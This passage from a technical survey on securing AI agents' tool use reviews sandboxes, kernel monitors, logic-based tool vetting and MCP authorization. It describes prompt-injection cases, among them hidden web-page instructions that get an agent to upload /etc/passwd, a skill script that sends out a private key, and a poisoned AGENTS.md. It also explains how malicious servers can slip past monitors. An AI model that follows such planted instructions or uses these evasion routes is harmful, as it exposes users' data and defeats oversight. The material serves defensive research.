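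Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But user review has also failed in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

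AgentBound should suffer less from this problem because it asks for permission when a server starts, not before every command. Users can also see the limit of the possible damage from a request for access to a folder, but they can learn almost nothing from a command like `python3 setup.py`. Nobody has tested how ordinary users respond to AgentBound's requests. A user in a hurry could approve the entire home folder to avoid being asked again, and the sandbox would then protect very little.

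Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, try to make it easier for users to grant narrow permissions. In their example, a user looking for prices in a sales folder clicks "Always Allow" for a file search tool, and the agent later uses the same permission to search the whole home folder. Their program, ConLeash, offers to allow searches in only the current file or the sales folder, and prompts the user again only if a call goes beyond that choice. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, it let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. The 16 participants in a user study granted these limited lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones through ordinary prompts.

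ConLeash checks the inputs of a call before the client sends it, and assumes the server is not malicious. AgentBound restricts the server's code but does not check the inputs. Using both would keep the request narrow and add a container to stop a dishonest server from exceeding its permissions while carrying it out.

### Installation, skills and remote servers

AgentBound restricts network access only after the container has installed the server's package. Packages from npm can run their own scripts during installation, while network access is still open. Containers normally receive their folders and environment variables when they start, so a malicious script could probably read any the user had approved and send their contents anywhere. The attacks by the key thief and the maps server ran after installation, so they did not test this. Installing the package in a separate container without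 any of the user's data would prevent this kind of leak.

MCP now has a rule that clients must obtain the user's explicit approval before they run any command to install a local server. Delimarsky (2025) proposed it in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which Model Context Protocol lists as final. The approval can stop a link from installing a server without the user's knowledge, but it does not limit what an approved installation can do.

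A container also does not restrict what enters the model's context. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the manifest to agent skills, which influence the model through instructions as well as code. It controls which instructions and documents a skill may load and which files and websites it may use, and denies anything not explicitly allowed. In tests with planted instructions in skills, it reduced the attack success rate from 35.3% to 20.7% when the instructions blended in with the rest of the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. The paper attributes the remaining successful attacks partly to overly broad permissions, and recommends lists of allowed resources for the riskiest permissions.

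AgentBound can't sandbox remote servers because their code runs on someone else's computer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, they can't access files on the user's machine. A remote PDF converter can't search the user's disk, but its operator gets a copy of every document the agent sends, and no sandbox on the user's machine can control what the operator does with it.

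## AgentSight: recording what a tool does while it runs

A sandbox limits what a server can reach but does not record what the server does within those limits. The agent's own log contains only tool calls and their results, so if a call starts a script that opens fifty files, the log has one line. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles all fifty requests, so a monitor there can record each one, but the kernel has no information about why the program opened the files. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that records both the agent's conversation with the model and the events in the kernel, then tries to connect them.

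### Two streams of evidence

AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Some of these programs capture the agent's traffic with the model, which is encrypted on the network, by copying the text before the agent's encryption library encrypts it or after the library decrypts a reply. This text includes the user's request and the model's tool calls. Other programs record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the processes it starts, directly or through other processes, which normally include a local MCP server. The agent's developer does not have to change anything.

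AgentSight then links events to model responses using three signals.

| Signal | What AgentSight looks for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Process lineage | The process descends from the agent | One server process may handle many different calls |
| Time | The event follows a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds | Another call, or a timer in the server's code, may fall in the same period |
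| Matching text | A file name, address or command from the response reappears in the event | A server can use addresses that the model never mentioned |

Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together establish causes "definitively", but elsewhere they more accurately describe the linking as heuristic. Finally, a second language model analyses the combined record as a security analyst would and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

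### Case studies and overhead

In the first of three case studies, an agent had to download and build a program. The project's README linked to a web page with hidden instructions to read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, and upload the file to a collection server. The agent followed them. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the whole sequence from the web page to the upload. The second model gave a high attack score because the upload did not fit the task.

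The other two cases concerned wasted effort. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect inputs, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six programming agents worked as a team, and the record of 3,153 merged events showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked.

These cases show that the method can work, but they do not provide an error rate. The team reported one attack and no set of harmless runs, so the second model's false alarm rate is unknown. That model also reads whatever text the attacker planted, which could mislead it too.

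The team measured the slowdown on three programming tasks, with three runs each. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later ran similar tests with five runs each and added its own monitor.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
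| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight agree partly by luck, since the results for individual tasks differ. Agents vary a great deal from run to run. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor with ten runs per task and found that the standard deviation of the running time was between 7% and 85% of the median. In 8 of its 12 comparisons the agent was faster with monitoring, which can only be chance. Monitoring evidently adds little overhead, but these tests are too small to measure it precisely.

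### A weather lookup, as expected and as recorded

Suppose a user installs a local server whose only tool, `get_weather`, is described as returning the current weather for a location, and then asks about New York. Given that description, we would expect the log to contain the model's call, the server opening its own settings, a connection to a weather service and a result. The table goes through an invented log that contains three more entries.

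| Log entry | Expected? | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls `get_weather` with "New York" | Yes | The agent requested this call | What the server's code will do |
| The server opens its settings file | Yes | The server had access to its settings | Whether it used them |
| The server connects to the weather service | Yes | It contacted the service it needs | What it sent |
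| The server opens the user's private login key | No | It had access to a file that a weather lookup does not need | Whether it kept or sent the key |
| The server connects to `stats.example.net` | No | It contacted an undeclared address | Whether it sent the key, the city or a usage count |
| The server writes a script to a startup folder | No | It made a lasting, undeclared change | What the script will do when it runs |
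| The server returns "72°F" | Yes | The agent received an answer | Whether the answer is true |

The three unexpected entries establish a mismatch, whatever the developer intended, but they do not prove theft. A connection to an unfamiliar address soon after the server opened the key is strong grounds for suspicion, but only the content of the transfer could confirm that the key left the computer.

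The log also does not prove that the question about New York caused the server to open the key, since the server might open it every minute regardless. A tester could check by leaving the server idle and then repeating the call several times. If the server opens the key only after calls, the call is the likely cause.

Bühler and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a skill for checking citations. The agent's log records one successful command, `scripts/sync_cache.sh`. The system calls show that the script started `curl`, a data-transfer program, which opened the user's private login key and connected to `drop.example.net`. The script then ran the citation check the user wanted, so the final result looked normal.

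### Effects with several possible causes

The startup script in the weather example is a harder case because the operating system runs it when the computer next starts, so the new process does not descend from the agent. AgentSight's filter would therefore ignore the process. Even without the filter, the time signal might not help, because it covers half a second at most and hours might have passed.

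AgentLoupe addresses this by attaching labels to files and network connections as well as processes. Each new prompt to the model gets a number, and the kernel labels the agent's process with it. If the process writes a file, the file gets the label, and any process that later opens the file inherits the label. Bao and colleagues tested this with an agent that installed an hourly job. The scheduler later ran the job, which opened a connection that gave an attacker control of a command line. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the request that had created the job. In another test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of guidance for programming agents, and a separate session later followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

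Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but they did not run it on these attacks. They also did not measure how often their own labels are wrong. A label can spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that dozens of unrelated programs later open, each of those programs would carry the label, even if the edit had no effect on what they did.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept this kind of error in *Agent-Warden*. Their monitor also passes marks between processes and files, and when a marked process ends, it marks the parent process too, even if no data passed between them. This preserves the trail when a short-lived program does the work and exits. A mark therefore indicates only a possible influence, not that particular data moved from one place to another. In their tests, the monitor caused a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%.

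These labels are a coarse form of the security classes in Denning's lattice. When several requests have influenced one file, the correct attribution may be a list of calls.

### Encrypted traffic and remote services

The weather log does not include what the server sent. AgentSight can capture text at the encryption library, but it has to find that library first. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation for a 2026 version, Claude Code and programs based on Node.js carry their own copies, which AgentSight usually locates automatically. It cannot trace the code editor Cursor this way and relies on Cursor's session files instead. A malicious server could encrypt the key with its own code before using any library, and AgentSight would then capture only unreadable data. When capture succeeds, the record may contain the user's prompts and the model's replies, so it also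 needs protection.

Tools can also be observed between the server and the internet. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built GrantBox, a container for testing agents with real MCP servers. Its logger intercepts the servers' outgoing web requests and records the service, the login steps and the parameters. Such a log would probably have exposed postmark-mcp, because the server had to include the hidden recipient in its request to Postmark.

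The team used GrantBox to test whether agents misuse real permissions. It connected 10 servers with 122 tools, covering email, files, databases and cloud computing, and had a language model write 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible excuse. The team then gave agents the ordinary requests and planted malicious ones in the material the agents read. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 500 tests.

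| Model | Chooses each step as it goes | Writes a full plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

The overall average was 84.8%. Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because a planted instruction stands out more against a fixed plan. The agents had no added defences, and the leading models of late 2026 may resist attacks better. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they decided whether an attack had succeeded, which matters when a model completes only part of a malicious request.

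Neither kind of log records what happens inside a remote service. If the weather server itself is remote, the user's monitor can record the city name sent to it and the temperature it returns, but not what the operator does with the city name.

### Behaviour that never ran

A clean log applies only to the run that produced it. The weather server might open the login key only for certain cities or only after a particular date. Model-carrying code had the same weakness when its models were learned from test runs, but its monitor at least stopped any behaviour that the tests had missed.

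The scanner in *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants recognizable values in files and settings, calls a server's tools, and looks for those values in the output that the model would read. The team found that many servers are hard to run, and only 35 of 100 code repositories completed a basic scan. They ran 33 of these again with inputs based on each tool's declared format, and planted values appeared in the output of 12. Some of these cases may be harmless, because a tool that only repeats its input also counts. The scanner skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write, delete or execute something, which makes testing safer but leaves out some of the most dangerous behaviour. Tan and colleagues note that finding no leak does not prove there is none.

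Sometimes a monitor records the first step of an attack before the harmful step has happened. AgentSpy applies fixed rules to system calls, such as a ban on opening private keys. Bühler and colleagues tested it on 50 runs, half of them with a malicious instruction in a skill. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. AgentSpy detected 14 of these and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. In all four misses, a script had added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program that stores and shares versions of code. The agent never sent any code there, and changing that setting is often legitimate, so no rule applied.

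Vetting can still use such observations, as ToolGuardian does by combining them with what a tool declares. But they can only show what a tool did, and it may be able to do things that were not observed.

### From seeing an effect to preventing it

A server can send a login key in a fraction of a second. AgentSight's second model reads the record afterwards, so its warning may help the user replace the key but cannot prevent the key from being sent.

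Members of the AgentSight team have since moved from recording actions to blocking them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks rules in the kernel and can deny an action or stop the program. A rule can depend on earlier events, for example by forbidding network access to a program that has read a file of secrets. When ActPlane blocks an action, it also sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can try a permitted alternative.

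On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. It slowed agents by 1.9% and a demanding compilation job by up to 8.4%. A model wrote the rules before each task began, so the protection depended on which behaviour those rules covered. ActPlane does not inspect file contents.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes a different approach to both attribution and prevention by running the agent inside a runtime, a program that handles the agent's requests for files, messages and other resources. The runtime records which model response led to which tool call, which permission or human approval applied, and what outcome followed. It does not need to infer these links from timing or matching text, because it handles each request itself. The links connect steps the runtime carried out, but they do not explain why the model chose a call, or whether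 the user's request or a planted instruction influenced it.

The runtime records the intended action before it contacts an outside service, then classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. For example, if it crashes just after asking a mail server to send a message, the message may have been sent even though no reply arrived. The outcome therefore remains unknown, and the runtime does not automatically resend the message.

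Zhang also separates this record from permission. If E is the set of all records, then

for every z in E, z is not a credential.

A log entry showing that the user approved an email yesterday cannot authorize another one today. Before sending it, the runtime must again check the agent's current permissions, the limits of the task, any required approval and the remaining budget. A separate check determines whether the data may go to that recipient. If past behaviour counted as authorization, a history of harmless weather lookups could gradually come to permit whatever the tool does next.

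In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorized, and refused no legitimate ones. A simple wrapper that asked for confirmation allowed 20 unauthorized actions out of 64. The scripts test the runtime, not a model's judgement. Zhang also built the comparison wrapper. All 12 further runs with a real model met the safety requirements and completed their tasks.

Agent libOS controls only what passes through its runtime. It could record exactly who requested the weather and why the call was allowed, but miss a local server's own code opening the login key. AgentSight could record that the key was opened, though linking that to a particular call would be guesswork.

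## ToolGuardian: logic rules over declared and observed behaviour

In July 2026 Ravindran and Deochake presented ToolGuardian, a system that uses written rules to decide whether an agent may use a tool. It gathers evidence about the tool and converts it into short statements that a program can process. It then applies its rules to vet the tool before anyone uses it, and again at each call to check whether the action fits the user's current task.

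The design is a response to attacks like postmark-mcp, in which an ordinary description hides harmful code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed that such tools are cheap to make. They had language models write 13 kinds of harmful function, such as stealing or encrypting the user's files, and the commercial models they tried did this for an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents per working tool. They also hid harmful functions in 5,727 real tools and tested six scanners on them. When they flagged every tool that any of the scanners marked as suspicious, they caught at least 78% of each kind of attack, but they also flagged about two thirds of the 1,147 harmless code repositories in the test.

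### Four layers of evidence

ToolGuardian collects four kinds of evidence, each more expensive than the one before.

| Evidence | How ToolGuardian obtains it | What it adds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Reads the tool's description, README and package details | What the tool claims to do | The developer may omit things or lie |
| System calls | Records the tool's requests to the operating system | File access, connections, new processes | A normal connection can look the same as a theft |
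| Mock execution | Runs the tool with sample inputs and imitation outside services | What data it read, sent and changed | Covers only what the inputs trigger |
| Source analysis | Examines the code without running it | Behaviour that no test triggered | Can report code that never runs, and needs the source |

Test runs alone can miss much of what a server is able to do. Tan and colleagues compared declared and observed network use in 33 runs of MCP servers. In 19 runs, the server's own information suggested that it could send data out, but it did so in only 5. In another 4 runs, the server sent data out with no such indication, although the program that classified the declarations may have got some of these wrong.

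ToolGuardian turns all this evidence into facts such as these, where `T` stands for the name of a tool:

```
capability(T, network_access).
effect_mismatch(T, undeclared_network_access).
```

The second fact records a mismatch between the description and the mock execution, but not whether the tool should be rejected. One organization could write a rule that rejects every tool with an undeclared connection, while another could write one that only issues a warning. DCIChecker, by contrast, uses a language model both to find a mismatch and to decide whether it is significant.

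### Answer Set Programming

ToolGuardian's rules are in Answer Set Programming (ASP), a language in which people state what follows from what and a program called a solver works out the consequences. Ravindran and Deochake introduce it with this rule:

```
deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule rejects any tool that can run commands and has network access. If the facts include both properties for a tool called `mcp_exec`, the solver derives `deny(mcp_exec)`.

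Rules can also contain `not`, which is true when the solver can't derive the statement that follows it. The published vetting policy admits a tool if the solver finds no reason to deny it, so a tool can't be denied for harmful behaviour that nobody detected. At runtime, however, the rules block any action the policy controls unless the solver can derive that the task permits it.

To test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set, we assume that those conclusions and no others are true, and use that assumption to settle every `not` in the rules. The set is an answer set if the remaining rules produce exactly the same conclusions. Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that several researchers developed this idea independently in the late 1980s, including one who wanted to explain negation in the programming language Prolog.

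ToolGuardian's published rules have only one answer set for any set of facts, because no conclusion depends on its own negation. The same evidence therefore always leads to the same verdict, and a reviewer can trace the facts and rules behind it. Some other programs have several answer sets, for example when a policy is ambiguous.

### Two admitted tools and a blocked sequence

In Ravindran and Deochake's main example, an agent reads records from a database and then updates an item in a GitHub project. It uses two harmless tools, and the published vetting rules admit both.

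| | Database reader | GitHub client |
|---|---|---|
| Reads database records | Yes | No |
| Sends requests over the network | No | Yes |
| Changes data on an outside service | No | Yes |
| Vetting decision | Admit | Admit |

The vetting rule rejects a tool only if it both reads sensitive data and communicates with the outside. It would reject a malicious database reader that uploaded the records itself, but neither of these tools does both.

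At runtime, ToolGuardian first checks each call separately. The task permits reading the database and updating the project, so both calls pass. It then checks the sequence. Let i and j be two calls in the same workflow. The rule blocks the workflow if

i comes before j, i reads sensitive data, j updates an outside project, and no exception permits the transfer.

The database read is a sensitive read, the GitHub update comes later and changes an outside project, and nobody has written an exception. The solver therefore derives a block, even though each tool passed vetting and each call was permitted.

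Such combinations often cause trouble. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) presents a program that searches for vulnerabilities by steering agents through chains of tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of testing confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications, and that 302 of them (82.7%) required more than one tool. Because such testing looks for chains, the share among all vulnerabilities may be lower.

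Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested combinations of agent skills that were each harmless alone. Attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time when one skill could find a target and another could act on it, but almost never when the agent had only one of the skills. In another test, a favourable report from a security-review skill led most of the models to proceed with a harmful installation more than 80% of the time. Advisory remarks from an earlier skill also raised agents' approval rate for risky requests from 15.7% to 27.0%.

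ToolGuardian's published sequence rule detects a sensitive read followed by an outside update. It would not apply to the favourable report or the advisory remarks, because those tests involved misplaced trust passed between skills.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) reports that skills which had each passed vetting could produce malicious behaviour together, but that some harmful goals remained hard to reach even when the chosen skills had all the necessary capabilities. Rules based on capabilities will therefore block some combinations that would never have caused harm.

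### Vetting 16 tools

Ravindran and Deochake tested vetting on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which they based on real open-source MCP servers. The malicious tools kept the original functions and descriptions but added harmful behaviour. For example, a PDF converter uploaded the documents, and three versions of the GitHub client deleted projects, altered their contents or misused the user's access tokens.

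ToolGuardian can reject a tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or fully. Only a rejection counts as a "no" in the scores. The table shows the results for the logic rules as each layer of evidence is added.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 | 81% | 0.77 |
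| Plus mock execution | 6 | 0 | 88% | 0.86 |
| Plus source analysis | 7 | 2 | 81% | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did worse than a program that rejects all 16 tools, which would score an F1 of 0.67. They admitted three malicious tools without restriction, but no harmless ones. This is odd because the malicious tools had the same descriptions as their originals, though other package details may have differed.

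F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.77 entirely because the rules stopped rejecting five harmless tools. The number of malicious tools rejected stayed at five. Ravindran and Deochake attribute the improvement to system calls, which exposed malicious tools that start other programs. System calls did lead the rules to restrict or warn about three malicious tools that had received full admission, but F1 does not measure this change.

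Source analysis lowered the score because it showed what tools could do but not what those abilities were for. The rules now rejected two harmless tools, including a terminal controller, which lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. Its code could start other programs, execute code and capture the screen. A malicious copy would have the same abilities, and the rules treated this combination as too dangerous.

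The drop from 0.86 to 0.82 reflects only three changed verdicts, one of which correctly flagged another malicious tool. Three is too few to conclude that source analysis generally makes vetting worse. Ravindran and Deochake describe the test as large enough to study the mechanism but not to represent the variety of MCP servers. Still, rejecting two of eight harmless tools would be a serious problem for a registry, because nearly all of its tools are harmless.

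The F1 score also doesn't show that the rules never admitted a harmless tool without restriction at any level of evidence, not even the weather lookup. The policy restricts tools that can start other programs or that combine sensitive data with network access, and many useful tools do one or the other. It also follows a "zero trust" principle for unverified tools, which may explain why simpler tools weren't admitted without restriction either.

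At the level with the best score, the rules rejected six tools and gave the other ten only partial approval. Two of those ten were malicious. The restrictions might have made those two harmless, but the experiment scored verdicts and did not run the tools under restrictions.

These results don't match the worked example, where the rules fully admit the database reader and the GitHub client. Neither tool ever received full admission in the tests. The published rules are abridged and can't reproduce the vetting results, so the complete policy must contain other rules that restricted both tools.

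### Logic, ordinary code or a language model

Ravindran and Deochake also tested two other methods on the same facts. One was a Python program that calculates a risk score from a tool's capabilities, origin and suspicious features. The other was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI language model, which received the policy as written instructions. The table compares their F1 scores for vetting.

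| Evidence | Logic rules | Python program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.56 | 0.56 | Undefined |
| Plus system calls | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Plus mock execution | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Plus source analysis | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Given only the descriptions, the language model rejected no tools, so its precision and F1 are undefined, but it gave warnings about five malicious tools. After mock execution, all three judges rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones. With source analysis, the Python program caught all eight malicious tools but also rejected five of the eight harmless ones.

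Ravindran and Deochake prefer logic because its verdicts are consistent and people can inspect and revise the rules, not because it is more accurate. It also takes little computation. For each tool vetted with full evidence, the language model processed an average of 2,156 tokens (words or pieces of words) and generated 584, while the solver's running time was negligible. The main drawback is the time people need to write the rules and exceptions and check the results.

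In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) give a better idea of when logic improves accuracy. In their method, a language model extracts facts from a question, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver applies the rules to those facts. They compared this with giving the model the whole policy and asking it for the answer. The results below are for gpt-oss-120b, which was also a judge in ToolGuardian.

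| Type of question | Model applies the policy | Solver applies the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball player transactions | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

Logic helped most with long policies that require calculation. It hardly helped with short conduct rules, where the difficulty is judging whether a situation fits the rule. ToolGuardian's published rules are short, and the facts were prepared before being given to any judge, which probably explains why the language model did about as well as logic.

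The tax questions also show a weakness of the solver, which applies a faulty rule as consistently as a correct one. Nair and colleagues tried four language models of very different sizes, and each scored 31% when paired with the solver. This suggests that most errors came from the rules, which another language model had translated from the tax policy, rather than from the facts. The researchers acknowledge that the translations had gaps in some subjects.

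### The runtime scenarios

The test of runtime authorization used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one type of sequence, the agent collects diagnostic information and uploads a report. In another, it makes a destructive change on the computer and then spreads the effects to an outside service. The three judges each received all four layers of evidence and a list of what the task permitted, and all three judged every scenario correctly.

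Ravindran and Deochake then removed parts of the policy to see what those parts contributed (ablation). They did this for the language model and the Python program, but not for the logic rules.

To interpret the results, one needs to know how many scenarios a judge should have blocked. Ravindran and Deochake do not give this number, but it follows from their scores. Without explicit rules in its instructions, the language model wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one, with an F1 of 0.84. If it should have blocked D scenarios, it correctly blocked D − 1, so

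F1 = 2(D − 1) / (2(D − 1) + 4 + 1) = 0.84.

The only whole number that gives this result after rounding is D = 14. The scores of the two reduced Python programs also imply 14. A judge that blocked every scenario without looking at it would therefore have an accuracy of 14/20 = 70% and an F1 of

2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 6) = 0.82.

The table adds this simple judge to the published results.

| Judge | Correctly blocked (of 14) | Correctly allowed (of 6) | Accuracy | F1 |
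|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three complete policies | 14 | 6 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Blocks everything | 14 | 0 | 70% | 0.82 |
| Language model without explicit rules | 13 | 2 | 75% | 0.84 |
| Python program without sequence rules | 10 | 6 | 80% | 0.83 |
| Python program, simplified further | 8 | 4 | 60% | 0.67 |

Without explicit rules, the language model scored 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 scored by the judge that blocks everything. It blocked 17 of the 20 scenarios and got only one more right than that judge. It had the same facts as before, so facts alone were not enough for it to recognize harmless work.

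The Python program without sequence rules had almost the same F1 but made the opposite kind of mistake, allowing all the harmless scenarios and missing four dangerous sequences. The simplified version did worse than blocking everything. All six dangerous scenarios it missed were sequences, and since at least two of the eight sequences were harmless, it must have missed every dangerous sequence.

These ablations confirm that the scenarios can't be solved without rules about sequences. They don't show that the rules would catch dangerous sequences in real use, because the same people wrote the rules and the scenarios together. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge this limit, saying the perfect scores show that the programs implement the intended policy, not that the policy covers everything a deployed agent might do.

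The ToolGuardian paper acknowledges that a wrong rule, a forgotten exception or a missing fact can make a solver's answer wrong, even though the solver is guaranteed to give the same answer every time. It recommends scenarios written by independent authors, tests that deliberately add errors to the rules, and proofs of the most important safety properties. It also notes that its sequences are short, while real agents may pass data through many steps and intermediate files.

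The researchers also supplied the list of what each task permitted in the scenarios. In practice, a person or a program would have to derive that list from a vague request such as "clean up old files", and the solver would not detect a mistake made at that stage.

### Order and information flow

The sequence rule checks whether a sensitive read came before an outside update, but not whether any data moved from one to the other. Suppose an agent looks up last month's sales to answer a question and then marks an unrelated GitHub item as finished. The rule blocks this workflow unless someone has written an exception. It could also miss a real leak, such as when the agent saves the records to a file in one workflow and publishes the file in another.

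The relaxed policy in model-carrying code had the same limitation, since it banned new connections after any sensitive read. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why a monitor cannot avoid it. One of his examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Whether a message reveals something about the file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. A monitor observes only the actual run, so it cannot enforce exactly the absence of information flow. It can only enforce a stricter policy that also stops harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids everything.

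For a Microsoft system, Schneider and colleagues assigned 16 security policies to 32 tools. Each policy specifies how sensitive the tool's data is, whether the tool can send data out and which parts of the network it may use. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested and keeps the strictest value of each setting.

| Mode | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
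|---|---|---|
| Every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Sensitivity levels may mix, but non-public data may not leave | 42.5% | 60.5% |

The team counted every possible combination, including many that no task would need, so these figures don't measure how much useful work the system would prevent. They also depend on how the team assigned the policies. In the stricter mode, this catalogue's email policy was incompatible with all the others.

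Schneider and colleagues also show why checking tools two at a time may not be enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. ToolGuardian's published sequence rule compares only two calls at a time, so the system would need further rules to detect such conflicts.

One way to reduce unnecessary blocking is to record which earlier results each action may depend on. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) do this in FORGE, the system they present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Its rules are written in Datalog, a simpler logic language that would also suffice for ToolGuardian's published rules. One FORGE policy blocks an outside message only if the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text. Under that policy, an agent could read the database and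 then update GitHub, as long as it had not also read untrusted text such as a stranger's web page.

FORGE treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence on its next action. If a single agent keeps its whole conversation in context, each action is therefore treated as dependent on almost everything that came before it. Distinguishing dependence from order is more useful when several agents work separately, because a sensitive read by one agent need not affect the others.

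Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of tasks and prompt injection attacks built by other researchers. The agents in both columns below also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request.

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed during attacks | 72.5% | 63.8% |

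FORGE stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also reduced the number of tasks agents completed by about a quarter when there was no attack. Under a stricter policy based on information flow, agents completed even fewer tasks (33.2%). ToolGuardian has no comparable figures because its runtime test scored only whether each verdict was correct, not whether agents could still finish their tasks.

### What the published rules leave out

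Ravindran and Deochake list tool provenance among the facts that ToolGuardian uses, but no fact or rule in their published listings mentions a publisher, a signature or a version. No published rule uses `effect_mismatch` either, although comparing declared and observed behaviour is one of the system's main features. The complete policy may include such rules. The experiments add evidence one layer at a time and never remove provenance or mismatches separately, so they don't show how much either contributed.

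In a mock execution of postmark-mcp, ToolGuardian could have recorded the attack's hidden recipient, but a rule about undeclared destinations would not have flagged the request to Postmark. To catch the attack, someone would have had to define a fact for recipients the user did not specify and write a rule that uses it.

That rule would also have needed evidence from the right version. If ToolGuardian had vetted version 1.0.15, it would have found only harmless behaviour. The published facts identify a tool by a name such as `tool_003` and don't tie it to a particular release. A hash of the package would show when the evidence no longer applies, at least for a local server.

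## AgentCap: a signed permission for each tool call

ToolGuardian's runtime rules depend on a list of what the user's task permits, which MCP does not supply. MCP's access rules determine which clients may use a server and for what kinds of operation, but not whether the user wanted a particular call. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that decides this for each call. If it permits the call, it issues a short-lived signed token, much like the capability tokens of Dennis and Van Horn.

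### What MCP's access rules check

The latest revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets optional rules for servers that a client reaches over the web. Local servers should take their passwords and keys from their environment instead.

Suppose a bank offers a remote MCP server with tools to check a balance and send money. The client's first request has no access token, so the bank's server refuses it and names its authorization server, the program that handles logins and issues tokens. The client opens a browser, where the user logs in and approves access. The authorization server then issues a token, which the client must include in every later request.

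Each token works for only one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and servers must reject tokens meant for others. A malicious server therefore can't take a token it has received and use it at another server, such as a bank's.

A token also has scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as `files:read`. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve a wider token. The server may decide which scopes a call needs based on its inputs, so the bank could require an extra scope for large payments. But clients should request the earlier scopes along with the new one, so an agent's access tends to grow during a long task.

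An agent with a payment scope can pay the user's landlord, but it can also pay a stranger whose account number it found on a web page, because the call to the bank doesn't include what the user asked for.

MCP's login rules have become much stricter without changing this. MCP had no authorization framework when it launched in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025, and tied tokens to particular servers that June (Dhamsania, 2026). The July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a login response, to stop attackers from mixing up responses from different servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision introduces no fundamentally new authorization concepts (Tabata, 2026).

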